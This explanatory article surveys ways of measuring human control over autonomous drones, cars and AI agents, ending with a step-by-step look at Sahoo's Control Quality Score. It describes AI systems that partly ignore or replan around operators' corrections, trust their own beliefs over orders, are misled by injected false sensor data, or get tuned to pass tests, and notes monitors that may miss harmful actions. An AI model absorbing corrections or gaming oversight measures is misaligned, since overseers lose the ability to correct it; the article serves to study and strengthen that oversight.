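# Measuring Human Control over Autonomous Systems with Composite Real-Time Scores

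## Human control, indicators and composite scores: the basic ideas

Human control here means the ability of identified people to understand, direct, correct and stop an autonomous system in time to change what it does. A composite control score is a single number, recalculated while the system runs, that estimates how much control people have over it at that moment. Researchers have proposed such scores for drone swarms, partly automated cars and AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with little step-by-step instruction). Usually, the system loses permissions when its score falls below a set limit.

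*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a hypothetical commander who supervises eight surveillance drones over a contested river crossing. The drones interpret orders in ordinary language, form their own picture of the area and revise their plans as they go. The commander's screen shows a Control Quality Score, the paper's proposed measure of human control, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes an adversary feeds in false sensor data that suggest a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones accept the data, and the score drops to 0.64. Five minutes later the commander orders all the drones to disregard the target. One of them acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, and software outside the drones' own planning limits all eight to actions they can reverse. Sahoo invented the case and its figures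 to illustrate the proposal, so they are not evidence that the score works. The score is meant to trigger a warning and a restriction before the loss of control does any harm.

### Supervising instead of steering

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this operator's job supervisory control. A person sets goals and limits, watches, and steps in now and then, while a computer steers from moment to moment. Aviation made this change early. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes how airliner autopilots turned pilots from direct operators into people who adjust parameters and set boundaries. One person can look after eight drones only because a computer flies them. This also distances the operator from the drones, who learns about them through displays and status messages and acts on them through instructions that the drones have to interpret.

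Writers on autonomous systems commonly sort them by the person's place in "the loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval before it takes a critical action such as firing. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person monitoring it intervenes. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene. Some autonomous weapons are in this last category. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates one may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

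These labels describe who holds the formal right to approve or interrupt. That may be most of what anyone needs to know about a machine that makes one visible proposal at a time, but it is much less adequate for a system that replans for hours. The label for Sahoo's operator is the same, "on the loop", at the start of the mission and at minute 28, when an order has lost more than half its effect on one of the drones. Longer missions make this worse, because each revised plan builds on earlier ones, and small authorised steps can add up to something nobody can undo. The operator's picture of the drones also becomes outdated between status reports. Sahoo calls the resulting gap "state divergence", and it means that a correction based on the old picture may no longer make sense in the drones' present situation.

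Approval can also be meaningless from the start. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) borrow the example of a worker whose whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on. The worker counts as being in the loop but has almost no control over the system.

### What makes control meaningful

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" to the debate on autonomous weapons in a 2013 report on British systems, as Liu and Xu recount. The term names a normative standard, which for some years had no worked-out theory behind it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based one on an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni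 de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them, so that different reasons would have led to different behaviour. Good results do not prove that a system meets this condition. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but someone then noticed that it relied on snow in the background, which most of the wolf photographs contained. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Measuring control from a mission log is difficult for the same reason, because the log records what the drones did under the orders they received, while tracking also concerns what they would have done under other orders.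 Finding out requires changing an order and observing the response. An operator or a monitoring program can do this with a probe, which is a small, harmless correction issued only to check that the system still responds.

The relevant reasons can belong to designers, legislators or others along the chain, not only to the operator, so a drone that refuses an operator's unlawful order may still satisfy the condition. A score based only on obedience to the operator would record that refusal as a loss of control.

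The tracing condition requires that, for whatever the system does, at least one human in the chain of design and use understands what it can do, grasps the moral stakes, and can properly answer for the outcome. That person need not have been in command at the moment of harm. A drunk driver who can no longer steer is responsible for the crash because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. Similarly, responsibility for an aircraft accident may go back to a pilot who skipped a check, or to designers who made the check impossible.

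Engineers cannot build directly from either condition. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) proposed four properties intended to be easier to build from. They arrived at these through structured brainstorming across their disciplines and illustrated them with a partly automated car and a program that scores job interviews.

The first requirement is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers use "operational design domain" for the roads, weather and traffic in which a system is meant to work. The moral version covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do, so a hiring program's domain might include reducing discrimination and giving applicants some say over how they present themselves. Second, people and machines should have compatible representations of the task and of each other. This requirement is not met when a driver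 believes the car is steering but the car has left the steering to the driver. Third, no one should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. A driver who may take the wheel at any time but has lost track of the traffic has authority without ability, as does a manager who signs off every recommendation from the hiring program. Finally, the machine's actions should be explicitly linked to people's decisions, so that those who decide know they are responsible and an investigator can trace an outcome back to the decisions behind it.

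Only some of this changes from minute to minute. A driver can quickly lose track of the traffic, and the driver's and car's representations of who is steering can quickly diverge. Designers settle the boundaries of the domain and most of the record-keeping long before the trip. A live score can track what changes during the trip, but its users have to assume that the rest is in order. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also warn that people need to deliberate in context about whether a system stays within its moral domain, and that some of what matters there resists quantification, which limits numerical scores as well as labels.

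### Control is not the opposite of autonomy

A measure of autonomy describes how much a system does without a person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue against assuming that more autonomy means less human control. Their best example is the collision avoidance system in airliners. In a split-second emergency, it coordinates with the other aircraft and steers clear, and pilots defer to it by default. They can still override it, and policies cover when they should, for instance when the other pilot has obviously overridden theirs. The system is highly automated but under fairly good control. A remotely piloted drone on a failing radio link has hardly any autonomy, yet its pilot may be unable to control it. Autonomy is also hard to measure in itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that a single ordered scale leaves out context and the differences between functions.

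Some military researchers would replace the word "control" with "command". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object that "control" presumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. Their model is an army in which a commander states the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and leaves the method to subordinates. The objection works against a narrow sense of control but has less force against the tracking and tracing account, which does not require step-by-step direction. The measurement problem is the same under either name, because a commander who gives only intent still needs to know whether the drones interpreted it correctly and whether a change of intent would reach them.

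### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-trust it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Act exempts purely military systems, so it would not cover Sahoo's drones.

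For weapons, the main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its expert group on autonomous weapons replaced the phrase "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Hepworth and colleagues note. In 2025 the group's chair was still asking delegations which factors should decide how much control is necessary and when, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and the chair told a preparatory meeting that it includes a requirement of human judgement and control. At that meeting, Russia said that states should choose the forms and methods of control for themselves (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). Türkiye's delegate had already said during the group's final session that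 the wording creates no new legal standard and does not demand constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript. On 21 November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief as saying that this path remains open. Neither Article 14 nor the chair's account of the UN report mentions a unit for measuring oversight.

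### Building a number

Anyone who wants a number therefore has to construct one. Suppose an operator has three readings for a single drone:

| Indicator | Reading | Worst tolerated value | On a 0–1 scale | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections obeyed, out of the last ten | 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Minutes since the operator last confirmed the drone's status | 3 | 15 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Seconds before the drone acts on a correction | 14 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

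Each row is an indicator, one measured quantity that the designer takes as evidence about human control. The readings come in different units, so they need normalisation, the conversion to a common scale. For the delay, this means 1 − 14/20 = 0.3. A weight sets how much one indicator counts in a sum. An aggregation rule is the formula that combines them, and with a weighted average the composite score is

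0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.75.

The designer divides the score's range into response bands and assigns fixed permissions to each. For example, a drone might fly freely when its score is above 0.7, take only reversible actions from 0.4 to 0.7, and hover and wait below 0.4.

If the delay grows to the full 20 seconds, the point at which the designer considers a correction too late to be useful, the third indicator falls to 0. The average drops only to 0.69, so the drone continues to operate under the middle band. This is compensation, in which a high value on one indicator makes up for a low value on another. Here, the high values for obedience and fresh status reports keep the average up even though nobody can correct the drone in time.

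A designer who finds that unacceptable can take the lowest indicator as the score, which is the rule Sahoo chose. The original readings then give 0.3, and the drone hovers. Averaging the indicators with equal weights gives 0.67, which permits only reversible actions. Or the designer might tolerate a delay of 40 seconds instead of 20, which raises the third indicator to 0.65 and the original weighted average to 0.82. The drone's measured behavior is the same in all these versions, but its permissions depend on the chosen rule, weights and tolerated delay.

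### Before deployment and during operation

The nine obeyed corrections could come from a test range last spring or from the past ten minutes of flight, and these are different kinds of evidence. A score computed before deployment describes a type of system across a set of prepared situations. In one test Sahoo proposes, operators write down representative orders and what they mean by them, a hostile test team manipulates the context, and the drones' interpretations are then compared with the written meanings. A second test measures how much a correction changes the system's behaviour and divides that by the change the operator intended. The ratio must be at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones. Such tests can be thorough, and their designers know the right answers in advance. But they cover only the situations that someone thought of, and a developer who knows the pass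 mark can tune the system to it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it.

A score computed during operation describes a particular system and operator at that moment. In Sahoo's river scenario, the drone that kept watching the false target scored 0.4 on the correction measure, well below the pass mark, and the imagined review afterwards calls for stricter certification of that class of drone. But operation provides little evidence for such a score, because an operator in mid-mission does not write out the intended meaning of each order and may issue only a few corrections in an hour.

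Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a car whose driver must supervise at all times and can take over whenever necessary. The car sounds a loud alarm when it needs help. A test before sale could confirm all of this, but not whether the driver is paying attention on the road. The car does not monitor the driver, so it cannot distinguish someone who stopped watching ten minutes ago from someone who is ready to brake.

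## What can be measured about human control

A camera aimed at the driver's eyes would help to tell these two drivers apart. Its readings would concern only one person's readiness to brake within the next few seconds. They would not show whether the carmaker can still correct a fault in every car it has sold, or whether people who live along the road have any influence over where such cars may drive. Every indicator of human control covers particular people, a particular part of the system and a particular length of time, and designers often don't state which they have chosen.

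A measurement may capture only some people's control over a system, depending on what the measurer can observe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how people use them as agents. For most of its customers, it sees only single tool calls, such as a command or a message to another program, and cannot reliably connect them into sessions. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that an agent that looks unsupervised in these data may have a human reviewer at the customer's end, whom the company cannot see.

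The part of the system being measured and the period covered matter as much. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) measures the autonomy of supply chain agents task by task, then adds up the results for whole systems. This is convenient but can miss harm that builds up across tasks, such as harm from the small authorised steps of Sahoo's drones. The period matters because an operator who can stop a drone within seconds may be unable to change the aim of the campaign. A minister may be able to cancel the campaign next month, but that is too late to stop the drone.

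Researchers have mostly tried to measure five things: what effect corrections have, how long they take, what the operator knows, how much of the outcome depends on people, and how people use the system. There is no standard set of metrics. In *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018) considered 188 articles and found no agreed list, and they found the same metric described in similar but different ways.

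### The effect of a correction

The most direct evidence of control is that a system behaves differently because somebody told it to. A designer can write the ratio behind Sahoo's correction test as a fraction:

effect = (behaviour without the correction − behaviour after it) ÷ (behaviour without the correction − behaviour ordered).

Suppose a drone spends 60% of its sensor time on a suspected target. The operator orders it to drop the target, and ten minutes later the share is 20%. If the designer assumes that the drone would otherwise have stayed at 60%, the effect of the order is (60 − 20) ÷ (60 − 0) = 0.67. But if the target was moving out of view and the drone would have cut the share to 30% anyway, the effect is (30 − 20) ÷ (30 − 0) = 0.33, half as large, even though the log is the same.

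Nobody can observe what a drone would have done without an operator's order. Engineers can estimate it from the drone's last plan or from a simulation. They can also send harmless test orders, called probes, at random moments and compare the drone's behaviour with its behaviour at moments when they sent none. Random timing gives better evidence because it makes the orders independent of whatever else is changing. However, a drone that reliably turns its camera by five degrees in response to a probe may still fail to abandon a target it has spent twenty minutes tracking when ordered to do so.

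The fraction is also misleading when the behaviour changes by the right amount in the wrong direction. For example, the drone might spend the freed sensor time on a second false target. The result also depends on when the designer measures it, because the drone might comply for a minute and then drift back to its earlier behaviour.

Some researchers measure what a person's attention does for performance instead. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, define "interaction impact", II(t), as a robot's performance on a task t seconds after the operator starts to interact with it. If IT is the length of the interaction, the robot's average performance over that period is

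(1/IT) × ∫ E[II(t)] dt, from t = 0 to IT,

where E is the expected value. A matching formula covers the period when the operator is looking elsewhere. The difference between the two averages is an estimate of what attention adds. It is useful for deciding how many robots to give one person, but it is a poor substitute for the effect of a correction. As a search robot gets better at working alone, attention adds less and less, even if the robot would still obey every order.

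### Time needed against time available

A correction that would have worked can come too late. The time needed runs from the first sign of trouble to the completed change in behaviour, and an indicator can compare it with the time left before the action becomes irreversible:

margin = time available − time needed.

Suppose a drone is 40 seconds from crossing a border. The operator takes 12 seconds to notice that the course is wrong, 9 to understand why, and 8 to choose and enter a new heading. The radio link adds 2 seconds and the turn takes 6. The total is 37 seconds, which leaves a margin of 3. If the operator is busy with another drone for the first 20 seconds, the total is 57, and the drone completes its turn 17 seconds too late.

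Queues like this one soon become the main problem when one person supervises many machines. Crandall and Cummings define interaction time as how long an operator needs to understand a robot's situation, decide what to tell it and enter the instruction. Neglect time is how long the robot can go without attention before its expected performance falls below a set threshold. With an interaction time of 20 seconds and a neglect time of 100, each robot needs the operator for 20 of every 120 seconds, so one person can serve six, a number researchers call "fan-out". An operator with eight drones that have these same times, as in Sahoo's scenario, would need 160 seconds for a full round. Each drone would then wait 140 seconds between turns, 40 more than its neglect time. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the time spent choosing which drone to turn to and the time a drone spends in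 trouble before the operator notices.

Average margins hide failures. If an operator has 40 seconds to make a correction and needs 30 seconds half the time and 44 the other half, the average of 37 seconds is within the limit, but half the corrections arrive too late. The share of occasions on which the operator was fast enough is a better indicator than the mean.

The starting point for measuring response times also matters, because times counted from a warning leave out the most dangerous cases, in which the software doesn't detect the problem. In an experiment by Crandall and Cummings, participants sent simulated robots into an unmapped maze to collect objects before the maze "blew up" after eight minutes. The display showed a warning beside a robot that had reached its goal, for instance, or that was still inside in the last minute without an order to leave. No warning meant that the software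 had judged the robot's progress satisfactory. Operators who rely on such warnings will respond quickly to the problems that the software detects, and slowly or not at all to the rest.

Designers can also give users as much time as they need by making the system wait. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, needs the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to a company study cited in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. This gives people a strong reason to turn approvals off.

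### What the operator knows and notices

The 12 seconds for noticing a wrong course apply only if the operator is watching. Human factors researchers call an operator's grasp of what is going on "situation awareness", and the easiest way to measure it is to ask operators to rate their own. Donmez, Pina and Cummings, in *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics*, argue that these ratings instead reflect how aware operators are of the gaps in their awareness, because an operator who has missed something usually does not know it. People also understand the question differently. In an experiment by Vidulich and Hughes, about half of the participants based their rating on how much information they had attended to, and the other half on how much they thought they had overlooked.

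Researchers get a more objective measure by stopping a simulation at random moments and asking the operator factual questions, such as which drone is lowest on fuel. They blank the screens so that the operator can't look up the answers, and the score is the share of correct answers. This works in a laboratory, but nobody can blank an operator's screens during a mission. Donmez and colleagues note that even in the laboratory, the interruption can disturb workload, performance and any measure that depends on timing.

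Gaze is easier to record while a system runs. A car with a camera facing the driver can compute the share of the last minute in which the driver's eyes were on the road, so 48 seconds out of 60 gives 0.8. This score can misrepresent attention, because a driver who daydreams while staring straight ahead gets 1.0, and one who glances at the instruments to check a warning gets less. Body signals can also be misleading. Researchers have used skin conductance, which rises with sweat, to measure workload, but stress raises it too.

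All of these are indirect. If the operator's job is to catch the system's errors, a designer can test whether the operator's interventions fall on the decisions that are wrong. Signal detection theory provides two numbers for this. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person tells wrong decisions from right ones. Response bias, written c, measures how reluctant the person is to intervene at all. Both depend on the hit rate H, the share of wrong decisions that the operator stops, and the false alarm rate F, the share of right decisions that the operator stops:

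d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 0.84 and 0.05 becomes −1.64. Suppose a system makes 100 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and three operators review the same set:

| Operator | Wrong decisions stopped (of 20) | Right decisions stopped (of 80) | d′ | c | Judged correctly (of 100) |
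|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 16 | 1.68 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 86 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.64 | 77 |

A and B are about equally good at recognising errors, but B is slower to step in. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a needless interruption. C stops one in twenty right decisions and one in twenty wrong ones, so C's interventions are unrelated to the errors. Yet C judges 77 decisions correctly, almost as many as A's 80. Someone who never intervened would also get 80, because the system is usually right.

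Anthropic's engineers worry about c when they write of "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. A log of approvals alone isn't enough to detect it, because computing H and F requires knowing which decisions were wrong and having enough wrong ones to count. Donmez and colleagues point out that in most domains critical events are so rare that an operator may go a whole career without one. A designer can plant known errors among the real decisions. But if the planted errors are frequent enough for good statistics, operators come to expect them and intervene more readily, which lowers c during the test but perhaps not on an ordinary day.

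### The human share of the outcome

An operator may recognise errors well and still have little influence on what happens. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes role responsibility, the duties assigned to a person, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome. An operator can have role responsibility but little causal responsibility because he or she lacks authority or because the system is opaque. This can also happen when an operator has full authority to override the system but rarely has information that would justify doing so. Such an operator may take the legal blame for an accident that he or she could hardly have prevented.

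One way to quantify causal responsibility works backwards from an event and gives a person a share of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the person's choice to decide the result. In a vote of three to two, each member of the majority has N = 0 and a share of 1. In a vote of five to zero, two others would have had to switch, so each member's share is 1/3. Douer and Meyer object that this method covers a single known event, whereas a designer needs an average over everything the system might encounter.

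Their own measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. Let Z be the outcome and Y everything the machine contributes. The human share is then

R = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z),

where H now stands for entropy. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the machine's contribution is known. If the machine's part settles everything, R is 0. If it settles nothing, R is 1.

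Take a weapon that recommends "engage" in half of all cases and "hold" in the other half, with a human who makes the final decision. Suppose the human departs from either recommendation 10% of the time. Half of the final decisions are still "engage", so H(Z) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits,

and R is 0.47. If the human departs from the recommendation only 1% of the time, R falls to 0.08, although this person still formally makes every decision. Douer and Meyer find that the human share is often low even when designers give people major functions, and they conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading as a guide to design.

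R measures how much difference people make, which is a serious weakness in a live indicator of control. A human who ignores the machine and tosses a coin leaves the outcome completely uncertain and gets R = 1. An expert who checks every case independently and almost always agrees with a very accurate machine gets 0.08, the same as a bored operator whose finger slips once in a hundred cases. The airliner collision avoidance system would also score low, because pilots normally follow it. Douer and Meyer reasonably assume that meaningful human control requires some causal responsibility, but more is not necessarily better.

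Estimating R also requires a long record of a stable system. The model assumes that the behaviour of the human and the machine does not change and that the analyst knows the probabilities involved, and it does not account for time. It is therefore better suited to comparing two designs than to measuring control at a particular moment, such as minute 28 of a drone mission.

### Records of use

Software can log approvals, interruptions and takeovers at almost no cost, so these records exist on a scale that no laboratory can match. Anthropic's study covered millions of interactions, including sessions in which Claude Code wrote and ran software for its users. New users let it work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. Someone who saw only these numbers would conclude that people give up oversight as they gain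 experience. However, the share of turns that users interrupted rose as well, from 5% among newcomers to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from start to stop.)

Anthropic thinks users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic also mentions other explanations. Experienced users may bring harder tasks that need more input, and the default settings push newcomers towards approvals. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. They interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

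Turn length is similarly hard to interpret, because a faster model does the same work in less time. An upgrade can therefore make an agent look less autonomous even if its users supervise it no more than before. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Fewer interventions can mean that a system has improved or that its operator has stopped paying attention. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The number of interventions is the sum of the errors that people catch and the correct decisions that they interrupt needlessly, and very different situations can produce the same total:

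| Per 100 decisions | Reliable system, attentive operator | Unreliable system, inattentive operator |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 2 | 20 |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 10% |
| Errors caught | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Correct decisions interrupted (1%) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Interventions | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Errors that get through | 0.2 | 18 |

In these invented figures, the number of errors that get through differs ninetyfold while the intervention rate is identical. Only a second source of information, such as an independent check of a random sample of decisions, can distinguish the two cases. Anthropic had such a source for its staff, whose success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled over the same months. This favours the reassuring explanation. But Claude rated success, so an error that both the staff and Claude overlooked would make both the intervention figures and the success rate look better.

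Anthropic also had Claude judge how involved humans were in tool calls by its customers' agents. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figure is probably lower. Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, but in 67% of calls for complex ones.

Trumpler and colleagues propose using such logs more systematically, to record when people delegate a task to an agent, when the agent consults someone before it continues, and when both work on the task together. These records help distinguish an agent's authority from its autonomy. An agent might have the authority to place any order below a certain value and still ask first every time, which makes it less autonomous in practice than its permissions suggest. When the researchers tested their autonomy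 score in the beer game, a simulated supply chain in which firms order stock from one another, the score was only weakly related to costs. Greater autonomy helped the firms furthest from the customer and hurt those closest, so the score doesn't measure how well an agent does its job.

In September 2026 Anthropic applied the idea of usage records to a whole organisation. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs, using a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. This is level AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work and is fully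 autonomous in none of it.

The definition of AL4 includes supervision, so the index assumes what a measure of control would need to test. Work supervised by operator A in the earlier table and work supervised by operator C would both count as "leads". The ratings also came from Anthropic's own models, which reviewed Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

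Asking staff has its own problems. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an employee survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and considered it little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted from its own research that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR later examined internal data and interviewed researchers. It concluded, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish put it in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is compatible with the 26%, because Claude may lead a quarter of the work without leading the most important parts. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted much of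 the evidence.

The company's automated safeguards produce equally ambiguous numbers. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and a monitoring program checked every action before it took effect. The program blocked one decision in 47,000, which could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything harmful or that the program rarely recognises it. A second program flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see around 50 of these.

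### Choosing among the indicators

Crandall and Cummings say a set of metrics should indicate how effective the whole team is, reveal the limits of both people and machines, and predict what will happen under untested conditions. The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Interaction time and neglect time partly meet it, because an analyst can measure them with a few drones and estimate what will happen with eight. An intervention count from a four-drone mission provides no comparable basis for prediction.

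Donmez and colleagues add practical criteria: what a metric costs, how much it explains, whether it measures what it is meant to measure, whether it yields enough data for statistics, and whether measuring it disturbs the work. They also note that operators compensate for extra work while they have spare capacity, so their performance on the main task stays steady and breaks down only once the workload is high. A live score based on that performance would show nothing unusual while the spare capacity was running out.

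Measuring more things does not solve the problem by itself. *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications* (Pina, Donmez and Cummings, 2008) recommends at least one metric from each of five classes: mission success, machine behaviour, human behaviour, the mental and physical state behind that behaviour, and collaboration between human and machine. When the team reviewed its own laboratory's experiments, it found that it had recorded mission success, reaction times and decision accuracy fairly consistently. It had neglected how operators divided their attention and how well they worked with the machine, although supervision was the subject of the research. It had also collected many metrics so closely correlated that the extra ones added nothing. Pina and colleagues attribute this to a preference for popular measures that are easy to gather. For AI agents, approvals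 and interruptions are the easiest to record, while measuring the effect of a correction and the operator's sensitivity to errors requires someone to intervene in the work or check it independently.

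## The Control Quality Score, step by step

Sahoo's Control Quality Score includes one of these harder measurements, the effect of a correction, alongside five other indicators. The score is the lowest of the six, and software restricts the drones as it falls. Sahoo proposed it in March 2026 within a larger governance framework for military AI agents. The framework has not been implemented, its drone scenario is invented, and Sahoo lists the calibration of the indicators as an open limitation. Even without an implementation, a reader can see that in several places the definitions don't fit together or the scenario's scores don't follow from them.

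### Six ways to lose control

Sahoo argues that AI agents have capabilities that earlier automation lacked, and that these create six new ways to lose control. An agent that interprets instructions can misread them, especially when an adversary has tampered with the context. An agent that plans can accept a correction and then replan around it so that little changes (an "absorbed" correction). An agent with its own picture of the world may trust that picture over what the operator says ("belief resistance"). Small steps can add up to an irreversible commitment, and the operator's picture of the situation can go out of date between reports ("state divergence"). Finally, agents that watch one another may mistake a neighbour's odd behaviour for an attack and raise their defences, which sets off the same reaction in others until the group breaks up ("cascade severance").

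Civilian AI agents sometimes fail like Sahoo's drone, which acknowledges an order and mostly carries on as before. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 165 tasks on test versions of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. They changed the request partway through, usually after 60% of the steps the agent had needed in an uninterrupted run. In one failed attempt, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland. The agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route.

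The strongest model in that test, Claude Opus 4.5, reached the final goal in about 55% of tasks when the user added a requirement. Most of the adjustment came within ten actions of the change, and success then levelled off. These rates probably understate how readily the models accept corrections, because an agent can accept a new instruction and still fail the task for other reasons. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

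Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, found something closer to belief resistance. They changed maths and programming problems while reasoning models were solving them. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the change came late. When it came 30% of the way through, about 80% of the resulting errors followed a pattern the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model fails to validate the new information and work it into its answer. A short addition to the prompt removed the problem on the easier maths sets and reduced it on the harder maths and programming. Nobody was trying to deceive these models, so the figures don't show how often a drone would ignore its commander. But they suggest that a correction test at the start of a mission could overestimate how well the system would accept correction at minute 28.

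### Six readings and their minimum

Sahoo assigns one indicator to each failure:

| Indicator | Calculation | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive alignment (n1) | 1 − average distance between the intended and the actual meaning of instructions | 0.7 |
| Correction impact (n2) | (measured change ÷ intended change) ÷ target, capped at 1 | 0.6 |
| Epistemic alignment (n3) | 1 − (largest gap in confidence ÷ largest tolerated gap), never below 0 | 0.6 |
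| Irreversibility remaining (n4) | 1 − (irreversibility spent ÷ budget) | 0.3 |
| Synchronisation freshness (n5) | 1 − (time since last synchronisation ÷ longest tolerated time), never below 0 | 0.5 |
| Swarm coherence (n6) | responsive and consistent drones ÷ all drones | 0.7 |

The score at time t is then

CQS(t) = min(n1, n2, n3, n4, n5, n6).

For interpretive alignment, evaluators give each instruction a distance between 0 (the drone understood exactly what the operator meant) and 1 (it understood something else entirely). If a drone gets eight of ten instructions right and two half wrong, the average distance is 0.1 and the indicator is 0.9.

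Epistemic alignment compares the drone's reported confidence with the operator's stated confidence on each key question in the mission. The indicator is based on the largest gap. If a drone is 90% confident that a target near the crossing is real and the commander is 20% confident, the gap is 0.7. If the largest tolerated gap is 1, the indicator is 0.3.

For the irreversibility indicator, each action has an irreversibility value between 0, for instance for reading a database, and 1, for transmitting authorisation to release a weapon. The software adds up these values and compares the total with a limit the commander sets for the mission. Synchronisation is a short briefing in which the drone summarises its beliefs, plans and commitments and the operator confirms or corrects them. A drone counts towards swarm coherence if it responded correctly to the latest probe and its behaviour fits its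 last confirmed orders.

Sahoo chose the minimum on the view that overall control is only as strong as its weakest part. Good scores elsewhere can't hide a failing indicator, as they did in the weighted average for the drone with the 20-second delay. But the minimum doesn't prevent this within a single indicator. Interpretive alignment is an average, so a drone that completely misreads one instruction in twenty still gets 0.95, even if that instruction was the order to hold fire. Swarm coherence is also an average, since it counts each drone as 1 or 0 and divides the total by the number of drones.

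### Permissions, alerts and the budget

The score determines what the drones may do:

| Score | Response band | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal operations | The mission continues with routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | More frequent synchronisation and extra probes |
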